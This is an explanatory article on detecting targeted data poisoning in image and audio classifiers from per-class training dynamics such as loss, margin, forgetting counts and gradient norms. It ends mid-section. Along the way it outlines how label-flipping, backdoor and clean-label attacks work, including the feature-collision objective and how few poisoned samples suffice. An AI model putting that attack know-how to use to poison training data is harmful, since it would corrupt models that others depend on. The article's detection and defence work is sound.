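# Detecting targeted data poisoning from per-class training dynamics

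## Targeted poisoning and why overall accuracy misses it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data. Some attackers want to ruin the whole model, while others use targeted poisoning to make it fail only on a chosen class, input or pattern. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the first kind "availability poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It notes that developers can usually detect such attacks because standard measures such as accuracy fall sharply. It describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

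There are few documented cases outside the laboratory. NIST mentions attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and an incident at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to make the classifier mislabel that family.

A defender can look for a targeted attack in the data, the finished model, or the training run. During the run, the defender can record training dynamics, meaning how the model's loss, confidence or gradients on given samples change. Recording and analyzing them takes effort, but may be worthwhile because overall accuracy shows so little of a targeted attack.

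### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sound clip, and outputs a probability for each class. A training sample is an input paired with a label, the class somebody assigned to it. The loss measures how badly the classifier's output fits the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

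Training lowers the average loss in small steps. For each batch of samples the training program computes the gradient, a list that holds for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. It then moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss on the batch, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so batches of 125 give 400 steps per epoch. A run may last 200 epochs. After training, the developer measures accuracy, which is the share of samples in a separate test set for which the model gives the true class the highest probability.

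This procedure doesn't check whether a label is right. A truck image labelled "car" has a high loss for as long as the model classifies it as a truck, and its gradient pushes the weights towards predicting "car". Large networks can fit such wrong labels completely. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels.

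### Four attacks

The survey by Zhao and colleagues sorts attacks by scope (one input, all inputs that share a pattern, one class, or all inputs) and by what the attacker changes (the label, the input, or both). Two other quantities matter for detection. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. The class share is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of training samples with the same label, and it can be ten or more times the poisoning rate.

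In **label flipping**, the attacker wants the model to classify inputs from a source class as a target class. To do this, the attacker relabels some source-class training samples as the target class, leaving the inputs unchanged. *GShield* (2025) describes this attack in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model while keeping their data private, and a malicious participant relabels all of its source-class samples. The number of flips needed seems to depend more on the size of the source class than on the size of the dataset. In the vehicle-sound experiment described below, the author reports that 48 flips were enough in a class with about 182 training samples. By contrast, NIST warns that flipping labels to degrade a whole model may take a large percentage of the data.

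A **backdoor** is a learned rule that makes the model output the target class when a trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The standard method is to add the trigger to some training inputs and relabel them as the target class. A universal backdoor works on inputs of any class, while a partial backdoor works only on inputs from a chosen source class. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) built universal backdoors into three simple, non-neural classifiers, using 8,000 training images of either handwritten digits or clothing. With 5% of the images (400) poisoned, the attack success rate (the share of attacked test inputs that receive the output the attacker chose) was between 96.7% and 100%. They did not test lower percentages, so the experiment doesn't show how few poisoned images would be enough.

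Backdoor samples can have correct labels, and they can lack a trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the inputs and leaves the labels correct. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more samples than dirty-label ones, which use wrong labels. An attack called FLIP changes only the labels, and the trigger first appears when the attacker uses the model. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that, of 1,500 flips for a backdoor that makes a model classify trucks as deer, 1,297 fell on truck images and 1,209 carried the label "deer". For a backdoor from dogs to cats, the counts were 1,416 and 1,499. A defender who assumes that all the poison is in one class, or shares one label, will usually be roughly right about FLIP but will still miss some of the poison.

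**Clean-label attacks on one target input.** Here the attacker wants the model to get a single test input wrong, say one particular photograph of a bird, which should come out as "dog". The attacker never touches the bird. The poison consists of dog photographs with barely visible changes, which keep their correct label, "dog". Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe several ways to compute the changes. In a feature collision the attacker solves

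$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - x_b\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the target input, $x_b$ the original dog photograph and $f$ the internal representation that a pre-trained network computes. The poisoned image looks like the dog to a person and like the bird to the network, so training the model to call it a dog drags the bird along. This needs a network whose representation hardly changes afterwards. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, drops that requirement: the attacker simulates a few training steps, checks how the model's loss on the target input has moved, and adjusts the poison accordingly. A later attack, Witches' Brew, makes the gradient of the poisoned samples point the same way as the gradient the attacker would like the model to follow.

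Targeted attacks need few poisoned images. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reached 100% success with about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 when the victim fine-tuned an existing CIFAR-10 network. When the victim trained from scratch, success rates of 40% to 90% required 500 poisoned images. That is 1% of the data but 10% of a class, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At the low end, a single altered dog image was enough for each of ten target fish images in a two-class set of about 2,000 images, where only the network's last layer was retrained.

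**Attacks that degrade a whole class.** The attacker may not care what the model outputs for a class as long as it is wrong. Simply flipping labels can achieve this, but the effect is not always large. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) continued training a working CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. Flipping only the labels of the poisoned trucks lowered accuracy on the truck class by 8.01 percentage points. Their own method lowered it by 51.14 points, and no other class lost more than 5.27. The method exaggerates the truck features of the poisoned trucks and labels them "airplane". It also poisons images of the other nine classes by strengthening their own features but keeps their correct labels, so most of the poisoned images are correctly labeled. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, adding 100 poisoned images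 to 1,000 clean ones reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 62%.

Plain flips were less effective here than in the vehicle-sound experiment, which used 48 flips, even though the number of flipped trucks was probably similar (about 50, if the poison was spread evenly over ten classes). The training setup probably explains the difference. Zhao and Lao fine-tuned an already trained model for 20 epochs at a very low learning rate, while the vehicle-sound model was trained from scratch on the poisoned data.

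### What a lost class costs in accuracy

Let $q_c$ be the share of test samples that belong to class $c$, and $a_c$ the model's accuracy on that class. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum $A = \sum_c q_c a_c$. Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy on source class $s$ from $a_s$ to $a_s'$ and leaves the other classes alone. Then

$$A - A' = q_s (a_s - a_s') \le q_s$$

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure on one class only if that class makes up a small share of the test data. The drop in overall accuracy cannot exceed that share, and it equals the share only if the model goes from classifying every example of the class correctly to getting every one wrong. With a thousand equally frequent classes, complete failure on one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With ten, it can lower it by 10 points, which few developers would overlook. In Zhao and Lao's CIFAR-10 experiment,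 the per-class changes add up to a drop of about 5.5 points in overall accuracy, assuming the classes were equally frequent in the test images.

Backdoors and single-input attacks cost even less. Ordinary test data contain no triggers, so a backdoor need not cost anything. One wrong answer among 10,000 test images costs 0.01 points, and that only if the target input happens to be in the test set. In the experiments of Khan and Abusaqer on digits, no backdoor changed clean accuracy by more than 1.15 points, even with a fifth of the training data poisoned; on clothing the worst case was 3.3 points. Random label flips at the same rates cost one of the classifiers up to 7.05 points. (Another, a random forest, lost at most 0.75 points to random flips, so accuracy is not a dependable alarm for untargeted poisoning either.)

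### Forty-eight trucks

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) appears to demonstrate the bound. The data are about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, in six classes. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, trams 6.3%, and trucks, buses, motorcycles and bicycles between 2.3% and 2.7% each. Dahme trained a small neural network to classify the vehicles from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, then relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the collection, and retrained. The reported attack success rate was 95.7%, meaning that the retrained network classified nearly all test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

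The experiment is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. It comes from a preprint whose only author is the chief technology officer of a venture capital firm, and it used three training runs per setting. It tested few trucks. About 182 of the roughly 260 trucks were used for training, which left 78 for validation and testing. One reported rate, 94.87%, equals 37 out of 39, which would fit a test set of 39 trucks. The baseline network was also poor, scoring little more than three points above the roughly 84% that a program would get by always outputting "car".

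The unchanged accuracy is hard to explain. Dahme reports that roughly 0% of trucks were classified as cars before the attack. If the clean model recognised trucks, losing 95.7% of a class with a 2.7% share should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%, but accuracy did not change. Perhaps the other classes improved by the same amount, or the clean model already misclassified most trucks, in which case the attack did less than the headline rate implies. Dahme does not report the clean model's per-class results, which would settle the question. He argues that a drop of this size would be smaller than the variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation. The most heavily poisoned setting also contains an error, since it requires 192 flipped training trucks when only about 182 existed.

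None of this affects the bound, which follows from arithmetic, but Dahme's statement of it needs two corrections. The bound depends on the class's share of the test data, not of the training data (the two agree if the test set is a random sample of the same collection). It also holds "regardless of attack method" only if the other classes keep their accuracy.

### What a confusion matrix shows

The obvious remedy is to look at each class separately in a confusion matrix. This table has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell counts test samples. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. If label flipping has taught a model to call trucks cars, counts in the truck row move from the diagonal to the "car" column. If 37 of 39 test trucks were in that column, the error would be hard to miss, however little it affected overall accuracy. The damage appears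 in the row of the source class (truck), although the flipped training samples carry the label of the target class (car).

Checking the confusion matrix works only if the test labels are trustworthy. Dahme assumes an attacker who can write to the annotation files or to the files that split the data. Such an attacker can also relabel trucks in the test set, so that the matrix counts the model's wrong predictions for them as correct. Rare classes also tend to have low accuracy without any attack, so a bad row is weak evidence of poisoning unless it can be compared with the same row for an earlier, trusted model. The classes may also be too coarse to reveal an attack. NIST describes subpopulation attacks, which target a group of samples with common features. If that group makes up 5% of its class, misclassifying all of it lowers the class's accuracy by at most five percentage points.

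A backdoor leaves the confusion matrix unchanged because clean test inputs contain no trigger and the model treats them normally. Khan and Abusaqer also measured macro-F1, the equally weighted average of per-class F1 scores, and under backdoor attacks it stayed within about 1.2 points of the baseline in all but one of 18 cases. A defender who already knew the trigger could detect the attack by adding it to test images, but would have little need for the test. An attack on a single target input also leaves the matrix almost unchanged, since it changes at most one count.

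A confusion matrix would have revealed the attack in Dahme's backdoor run, although Dahme lists the matrix as unable to detect backdoors. The poisoned model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the trigger. Dahme had relabelled about a quarter of the training trucks, so the attack was in effect a label flip.

### MetaPoison's training curves

Developers also watch accuracy during training, and in 2020 Huang and colleagues tested whether their attack changed it. They picked one image of a bird that the attack should make the model classify as a dog, then trained 72 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned. Accuracy on the training set rose at the same speed in all three groups and was nearly perfect after about 50 epochs. Validation accuracy, measured on images outside the training set, settled near 80% in all three. They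 concluded that the poison could not be detected from training or validation curves.

One curve, the attacker's loss on the target bird, did separate the groups. This loss is negative when the model classifies the bird as a dog. It rose to about 12 in the clean models, fell to about −6 in the models with 5% poison, and stayed around zero in those with 0.5%. Anyone who knew which image to watch could clearly see the attack during training, but a defender normally doesn't know which image that is.

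This result is narrower than the conclusion the authors drew from it. Their curves show accuracy averaged over all samples. In the 0.5% group, 250 poisoned images among 50,000 have too little weight to noticeably change that average, just as 48 trucks would among 9,600 vehicles. The authors did not track the loss of individual training samples or group the curves by class.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

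Methods that do follow individual samples end by flagging some of them as suspicious, and three numbers describe how well they do it:

- The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples that the method flags. Other fields call it recall or the true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the method flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

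Suppose a training set of 50,000 samples contains 500 poisoned ones, and a detection method flags 450 of those and 495 of the 49,500 clean samples. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. Its precision is 450 out of 945, or 48%, so slightly more than half of the samples it flags are clean. If poisoned samples were rarer, the same two rates would give even lower precision. Accuracy is as poor a measure of the detection method as it is of the classifier, because a method that flagged nothing would classify 99% of these samples correctly.

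Computing any of the three numbers requires knowing which samples are poisoned. A defender with a suspect dataset doesn't know this, unlike researchers who plant the poison themselves. A high detection rate also doesn't guarantee a safe model. If 25 poisoned images are enough for an attack and the attacker has planted 500, a method that finds 90% of them leaves 50 in the training set, which is still enough for the attack.

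## What to record during training and how poisoned samples change it

A training program computes the loss of every sample, averages the losses over the batch and discards the individual values. Saving these values, each with the index of its sample, takes little storage. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 losses per epoch at four bytes each take up 40 megabytes over 200 epochs.

In the formulas below, $y_i$ is the label of sample $i$ in the training set. Several papers call it the true or "gold" label, but for a relabelled sample it is the label the attacker chose.

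### Loss, confidence and variability

Let $p_i^{(e)}$ be the probability that the model gives to $y_i$ at epoch $e$. The loss is $\ell_i^{(e)} = -\log p_i^{(e)}$, and its values over all $E$ epochs form the sample's loss trajectory. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, condense the trajectory into two numbers. Confidence is the mean probability of the label, and variability is its standard deviation:

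$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)} - \hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

A sample that the model always gets right has high confidence and low variability. One that it always gets wrong also has low variability, but its confidence is low. Variability is high when the model's output on a sample keeps changing.

Both numbers can be computed from the stored losses, because $p = e^{-\ell}$. The definition uses the weights at the end of each epoch, so following it exactly takes an extra forward pass over the training set, which adds roughly a third to the computation. Logging the values during training avoids the extra pass, but the weights then differ slightly from batch to batch.

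Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how wrong labels change these numbers by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers each, and retraining a language model on it. The confidence of the flipped samples fell noticeably, and their variability rose somewhat. A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated flipped from unflipped samples perfectly, while one that used only variability reached an F1 score of 70%. This was an easy test. They flipped only samples that were easy for the model, so confidence started high, and half of the samples in the test were flipped. They also didn't target any particular class.

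### Margin and forgetting

The network's raw scores for the classes, before it turns them into probabilities, are its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The margin is the label's logit minus the largest of the others:

$$M_i = z_{y_i} - \max_{k \neq y_i} z_k$$

The margin is negative when the model misclassifies the sample. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averages it over epochs. In the paper's example, a bird is labelled "dog". The gradient from that image raises its dog logit, but the gradients from correctly labelled birds raise its bird logit, so its margin stays below that of a real dog for much of the training. In a comparison of one clean and one mislabelled CIFAR image, the margins at single epochs crossed several times, but the running averages separated after the first few epochs. Zero is not a safe threshold for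 the average, because up to 40% of the clean samples in CIFAR-100 had a negative average when 40% of the labels were wrong.

Storing all ten logits for CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs takes 400 megabytes, and a thousand classes would make the log a hundred times larger. Keeping only the margin and the index of the other class with the highest logit is enough.

A cruder signal is how often the model learns and forgets a sample. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count a learning event when the model goes from misclassifying a sample to classifying it correctly, and a forgetting event when the reverse happens. Checking every sample after every update would take too much computation, so they check a sample only when it comes up in a batch, which gives a lower bound on the true count. For each sample, the program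 needs to store only the last outcome and a count of forgetting events. If every sample starts as "wrong", the number of learning events equals that count, plus one if the sample is currently right. A sample that the model never learns has no forgetting events, so a defender who ranks by the count alone would put it among the cleanest. Toneva and colleagues rank such samples as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

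"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The most forgotten samples were mislabelled, and every mislabelled sample counted as forgettable. Forgetting counts looked much the same when the paper instead added heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images and kept their labels. A high count therefore marks a sample as atypical, but poisoning is only one possible reason.

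All these signals overlap. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, computed loss, accuracy, margin, forgetting and several gradient scores for CIFAR-10 and found that a single underlying component explained most of the variation among them. Their data contained no planted poison, so some signal may still detect poison especially well. But the result suggests that a defender gains little by logging several measures of sample difficulty. Loss, margin and the index of the highest-scoring other class take up 90 megabytes for the CIFAR-10 run above, and all the signals described so far can be computed from them.

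### Gradient norm

The gradient of a single sample's loss, $g_i = \nabla_\theta \ell_i$, is the change that sample alone would make to the weights, up to sign and learning rate. Storing the full gradient for every sample is impractical because one epoch of CIFAR-10 would fill about 2.2 terabytes for a network with 11 million weights. The norm $\|g_i\|$ takes only one number per sample to store, but standard software returns only the gradient summed over the batch.

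The obvious workaround is to run backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, separately for each sample. This roughly doubles the number of operations and is slower still in practice, since the hardware can no longer process a batch in parallel. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, gave a much cheaper method for fully connected layers. If $h$ is the vector that enters a layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, then the gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product of the two, and

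$$\|\nabla_W \ell_i\|^2 = \|h_i\|^2 \, \|\delta_i\|^2$$

Ordinary backpropagation already computes both vectors. For a batch of $m$ samples and a network with $n$ layers of width $p$, the formula adds on the order of $mnp$ operations to the $mnp^2$ that training needs.

Layers that apply the same weights at many positions, as in text models, are harder to handle because the gradient is a sum of outer products. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) explains that for a sequence of $T$ positions, the corresponding formula needs memory that grows with $T^2$. For long sequences, computing each sample's full gradient becomes more efficient. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes a mixed method that uses the more efficient option at each layer, and reports that it adds almost no overhead.

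Gradient norms are also noisy early in training. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) found that norms from the early part of a single run failed to pick out the important samples, and that the scores became useful only after averaging over several runs (the paper used ten). The published version also reported good results for scores computed before any training, but Kirsch later traced those results to a software bug, and the scores perform poorly in the corrected version. The paper aimed to discard superfluous data, not to find poison, but a defender who logs gradient norms early in one run should expect the same noise. The paper also proposed a substitute that takes less compute, the norm of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, which approximates the gradient norm well after a few epochs.

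### The error at the output layer

That difference is the gradient at the last layer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the cross-entropy loss for label $y$ is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the label's own logit and nothing for the others. Hence

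$$\delta_k = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The gradient for the weights leading into output neuron $k$ is $\delta_k h$, with $h$ the vector of activations that enter the layer.

The errors $\delta_k$ add up to zero. The label's neuron has an error of $-(1 - p_y)$, which raises its logit, and an error of $+(1 - p_y)$ is split among the other neurons in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the network gives an image of a truck 90% for "truck", 5% for "car" and 5% for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes together. With the correct label, the errors are $-0.10$ on the truck neuron and $+0.05$ on the car neuron. If an attacker has relabelled the image as a car, they are $+0.90$ and $-0.95$, while the other eight neurons still share only 0.05, so almost all of the error is on the neurons of the source and target classes.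 The norm of the error vector rises from 0.11 to 1.31, and since $h$ is the same in both cases, the gradient at the output layer also grows more than elevenfold.

This pattern is strongest in the middle of training. At the start, the network assigns each class a probability of about 10%, so the error on the source neuron is the same $+0.1$ as on every other wrong class. At the end, if the network has memorised the flipped label, all the errors are close to zero. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, argue that the errors on the source and target neurons stay large while those on the other neurons fade, because attackers and honest participants pull the source and target neurons in opposite directions. In ordinary training on one pooled dataset, this should hold only until the network memorises the flips.

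Flipped samples also start to look normal when they are common enough. Pleiss and colleagues consider birds of which 40% carry the label "dog". A network that can't tell the flipped birds from the rest gives every bird about 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog". A flipped bird then has errors of $\pm 0.6$ and a clean one $\mp 0.4$. These errors cancel exactly when summed over all birds, so the class as a whole no longer moves the output layer, though each sample still has a sizeable gradient. The margins of flipped and clean birds also move towards each other. Their method found most of the flipped samples when 20% of each class was relabelled, but missed many at 30% and 40%. The 48 flipped trucks in the vehicle-sound experiment were about 26% of the truck training samples, between the 20% and 30% levels.

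Other attacks leave a weaker or briefer signal. The samples in a universal dirty-label backdoor come from many classes, so they have only the target neuron in common. A clean-label poison, such as a dog image altered so that its internal representation resembles a bird's, produces a positive error at the bird neuron, but the size of that error depends on the alteration.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean samples on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In one experiment, they blended images of coats into 100 images of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones throughout training and pointed in the opposite direction. In a backdoor experiment, they added a white square to 1% of the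 images and labelled them "coat". The difference was large in the early epochs and shrank as the network learned the square. The network had already trained on the clean data in the backdoor experiment and in one of two runs of the blending experiment, so its clean gradients were small from the start. Training from scratch would probably show less contrast.

### What grouping by class does

Group the samples by the label they carry. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of one group is poisoned (this is the class share), that the clean samples have mean loss $\mu$, and that the poisoned ones have mean loss $\mu + D$ at the same epoch. The mean of the whole group is

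$$(1-q)\mu + q(\mu + D) = \mu + qD$$

For the variance, assume that losses spread equally within the clean and the poisoned part, with variance $w^2$. The clean samples lie on average $qD$ below the new group mean and the poisoned ones $(1-q)D$ above it, which adds

$$(1-q)(qD)^2 + q\big((1-q)D\big)^2 = q(1-q)D^2$$

so the group variance is $w^2 + q(1-q)D^2$. The same algebra works for confidence, margin or any other signal.

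To judge a shift in the class mean, you need to know how much that mean varies between clean runs. This example assumes a standard deviation of 0.01 and a dataset with 5,000 images per class. A dirty-label attack that adds 500 relabelled images to a class gives a poisoned fraction of $q = 500/5{,}500$, or 9.1%. A clean-label attack that alters 25 of the class's own images gives 0.5%.

| Attack | $q$ | $D$ | Shift of the mean | In run-to-run spreads | Added variance |
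|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images added | 9.1% | 0.5 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 0.021 |
| 500 images added | 9.1% | 2.0 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.33 |
| 25 images altered | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0012 |
| 25 images altered | 0.5% | 2.0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.020 |

With $D = 0.5$, the larger attack moves the class mean by about 4.5 spreads, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The smaller attack moves it by a quarter of a spread, which is too small to detect. Averaging over repeated runs would help in principle, but raising a quarter of a spread to three spreads would take 144 runs, even if the defender knew the clean mean exactly. The variance is no better for detecting the smaller attack. If the losses within the class have a standard deviation of 0.5, the attack's 25 images raise the variance by half a percent.

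The spread of 0.01 is an assumption, and everything in the table scales with it. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 accuracy varied fairly little over 500 seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), but the mean loss of one class is likely to vary more than the accuracy of the whole model. If a seed makes all trucks a little harder, averaging over more trucks won't remove that effect. A defender can measure the spread by training a few times on data known to be clean.

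The sign of $D$ can also change during training. A backdoor sample starts with a high loss because it is mislabelled, but once the network has learned the trigger, its loss may drop below that of ordinary samples. These two phases can cancel in an average over all epochs, so the class mean should be tracked epoch by epoch.

The source class's loss can rise even though the class contains no poison. If the 500 added "cars" are relabelled trucks, 4,500 correctly labelled trucks remain. While the network can't tell relabelled trucks from correctly labelled ones, it minimizes its loss by giving every truck a 10% probability of being a car. The correctly labelled trucks then have a loss of $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105, rather than near zero, a difference of ten times the run-to-run spread.

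### When to look inside the class

A class average is enough to detect poisoning when $q|D|$ is several times the run-to-run spread. With a spread of 0.01, a threshold of three spreads and $D = 0.5$, the altered images must make up at least 6% of the class, or about 300 of 5,000. Attacks that relabel hundreds of images can meet this condition. MetaPoison's 500 images, 10% of a class, also exceed that share, but they keep their correct labels, so $D$ may be much smaller than 0.5. The 25-image version against a fine-tuned network would need a $D$ of 6, which means the network is almost certain the label is wrong.

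Below the threshold, one has to examine the distribution of losses within the class, and its tail helps only if $D$ is large compared with the standard deviation $w$ of those losses. Suppose both are 0.5 and the losses follow a normal distribution. Half of the 25 poisoned images then lie above $\mu + D$, along with about 790 clean ones. If $D$ is instead three times $w$, only about seven clean images lie above $\mu + D$ with that half, and a person could inspect them all. Real losses usually have a longer tail of difficult but clean samples, so these figures are optimistic.

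If the tail contains too many clean samples, a defender has to rely on the poisoned samples resembling one another in some other way. The error vector helps because it shows which class, other than the label, the network gives the highest probability. Among the images labelled "dog", a defender can compare only those whose highest other class is "bird", which removes most of the difficult dogs that the network confuses with cats or horses. Poisoned samples may also cluster because their loss trajectories have the same shape, and detectors discussed later use this.

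### Augmentation, learning rate and seed

Most image training uses augmentation, meaning that the program randomly flips or crops each image every time it comes up. A sample's loss then varies from epoch to epoch for reasons unrelated to its label, which inflates variability and forgetting counts. A crop may also cut off a trigger in the corner of an image, and for that epoch the backdoor sample is simply a mislabelled one. A separate pass over the unaltered images avoids both effects. Averaged signals do seem to survive augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, removing the samples that Pleiss and colleagues flagged cut the test error from 43% to 12% with augmentation and from 51% to 20% without it. (These are errors of the retrained classifier, not detection rates.)

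The learning rate determines how quickly the network memorises odd samples. Many schedules hold it high and then cut it in steps, and after a cut the network fits samples it had not fit before, so Pleiss and colleagues stop measuring before the first cut. Measurements from early epochs may be nearly as useful as those from a full run. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from a shortened run correlated well with variability from a complete one, and in the 200-epoch runs of Toneva and colleagues the ranking by forgetting events was usable after about 25 epochs and very stable after 75. Some schedules raise the rate again at intervals. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) trained a brain-scan network repeatedly with small perturbations and found that the runs drifted apart mainly after such restarts. The run-to-run spread therefore changes during training, and a defender should estimate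 it at the epoch where the comparison takes place.

A single run is more reliable for describing the dataset as a whole than for ranking individual samples. Toneva and colleagues report a correlation of 89% between the forgetting counts of different seeds, and Swayamdipta and colleagues report one of at least 0.75 for confidence and variability. These correlations cover the whole dataset and are dominated by a few very hard and many very easy samples. Kwok and colleagues trained the same network 40 times and looked at individual ranks. Even after averaging over five runs, the median sample's rank differed between two such averages by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places in CIFAR-10. Difficult samples, which usually include the mislabelled ones, varied most.

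Grouping by class makes the ranking of individual samples even noisier. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) define a score's reliability as the share of the differences between samples that would reappear with a new seed. They estimated it within single classes of CIFAR-100, about 500 images each, for an early error norm and for a measure of how much the label's probability fluctuates. Some of the estimates were near or below zero, even with scores averaged over two seeds. True reliability can't be negative, so a negative estimate means only that the noise was too large to measure the signal. In such a class, which samples score highest in one run depends largely on the seed, and a defender who wants to flag individual samples has to average over more full training runs.

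## Finding the affected class

A defender who suspects targeted poisoning seldom knows which class to examine. The per-sample log can narrow the search:

1. Group the training samples by the label they carry, and compute the mean and variance of the loss for each class at every epoch. Do the same for a held-out set.
2. Compare each class with its own history. If $m_c(e)$ is the mean loss of class $c$ at epoch $e$, and $\bar m_c(e)$ is its average over earlier runs with the same settings, the change is $d_c(e) = m_c(e) - \bar m_c(e)$.
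3. Compare the classes with one another by subtracting the median of $d_c(e)$ over all classes. A new learning rate or software version tends to move every class, while targeted poisoning usually moves one or two.
4. Take the classes with the largest remaining change, measured in run-to-run spreads, and check whether the samples inside them form two populations.

A defender with no earlier runs to compare against will mostly flag classes that are hard to learn even without poisoning. Earlier runs help only if their data were clean, since any poison already present becomes part of the baseline. With many classes and epochs, some changes will also look large by chance.

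### Which class's curve moves

A label flip shows in both the source class and the target class, but not equally. Suppose the attacker relabels a fraction $f$ of the $n_s$ source-class samples, and the target class has $n_t$ samples of its own. Until the network can tell the relabelled samples apart, it gives every source-class input a probability $f$ for the target class, as in the earlier truck example. If all losses would otherwise be close to zero, the two class means rise by about

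$$\Delta_{\text{source}} = -\log(1-f), \qquad \Delta_{\text{target}} = \frac{f n_s}{n_t + f n_s}\,(-\log f)$$

The table applies this to 500 relabelled trucks in CIFAR-10 and to the 48 in the vehicle-sound experiment. Dahme reports about 8,100 car recordings in total. If 70% of them were used for training, as with the trucks, the training set had about 5,700 car recordings.

| Trucks relabelled as cars | Share of trucks lost | Class share among "cars" | Rise in truck loss | Rise in car loss |
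|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 5,000 (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 9.1% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 48 of 182 (vehicle sounds) | 26% | 0.8% | 0.31 | 0.011 |

The target class moves more when the classes are equally large, but nearly all of the movement is in the source class when that class is rare and the target class is common. A rise of 0.011 in the car class is about the size of the run-to-run spread assumed earlier, so a defender who watched only that class would see nothing. The truck class has 134 clips left, so its mean probably varies more between runs, though Dahme doesn't report by how much. Even if the spread were 0.1, ten times the earlier assumption, its rise would be three times the spread.

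Watching only the source class isn't enough either, because the truck clips that remain in it are all correctly labelled. But if the network now gives those clips a high probability of "car", the defender can search the clips labelled "car" for those the network gives a high probability of "truck".

Both rises shrink once the network memorises the labels, but the loss on held-out trucks stays high, which is why the first step includes a held-out set. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) reports held-out accuracy for federated training on CIFAR-10, in which 20 participants had equal mixes of classes and the attackers among them relabelled all their dogs as cats. With two attackers, overall accuracy stayed at about 77%, while accuracy on dogs fell from 63.6% to 55.2%. With four, overall accuracy was 75.3% and accuracy on dogs was 44.0%.

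A backdoored model still classifies clean source-class inputs correctly, so the defender can find the attack only in the target class. The same is true of clean-label attacks, where the altered samples keep their original class labels.

### Mutual information, class by class

Does the target class stand out under a backdoor attack? Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, studied this with a more elaborate signal than the loss. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

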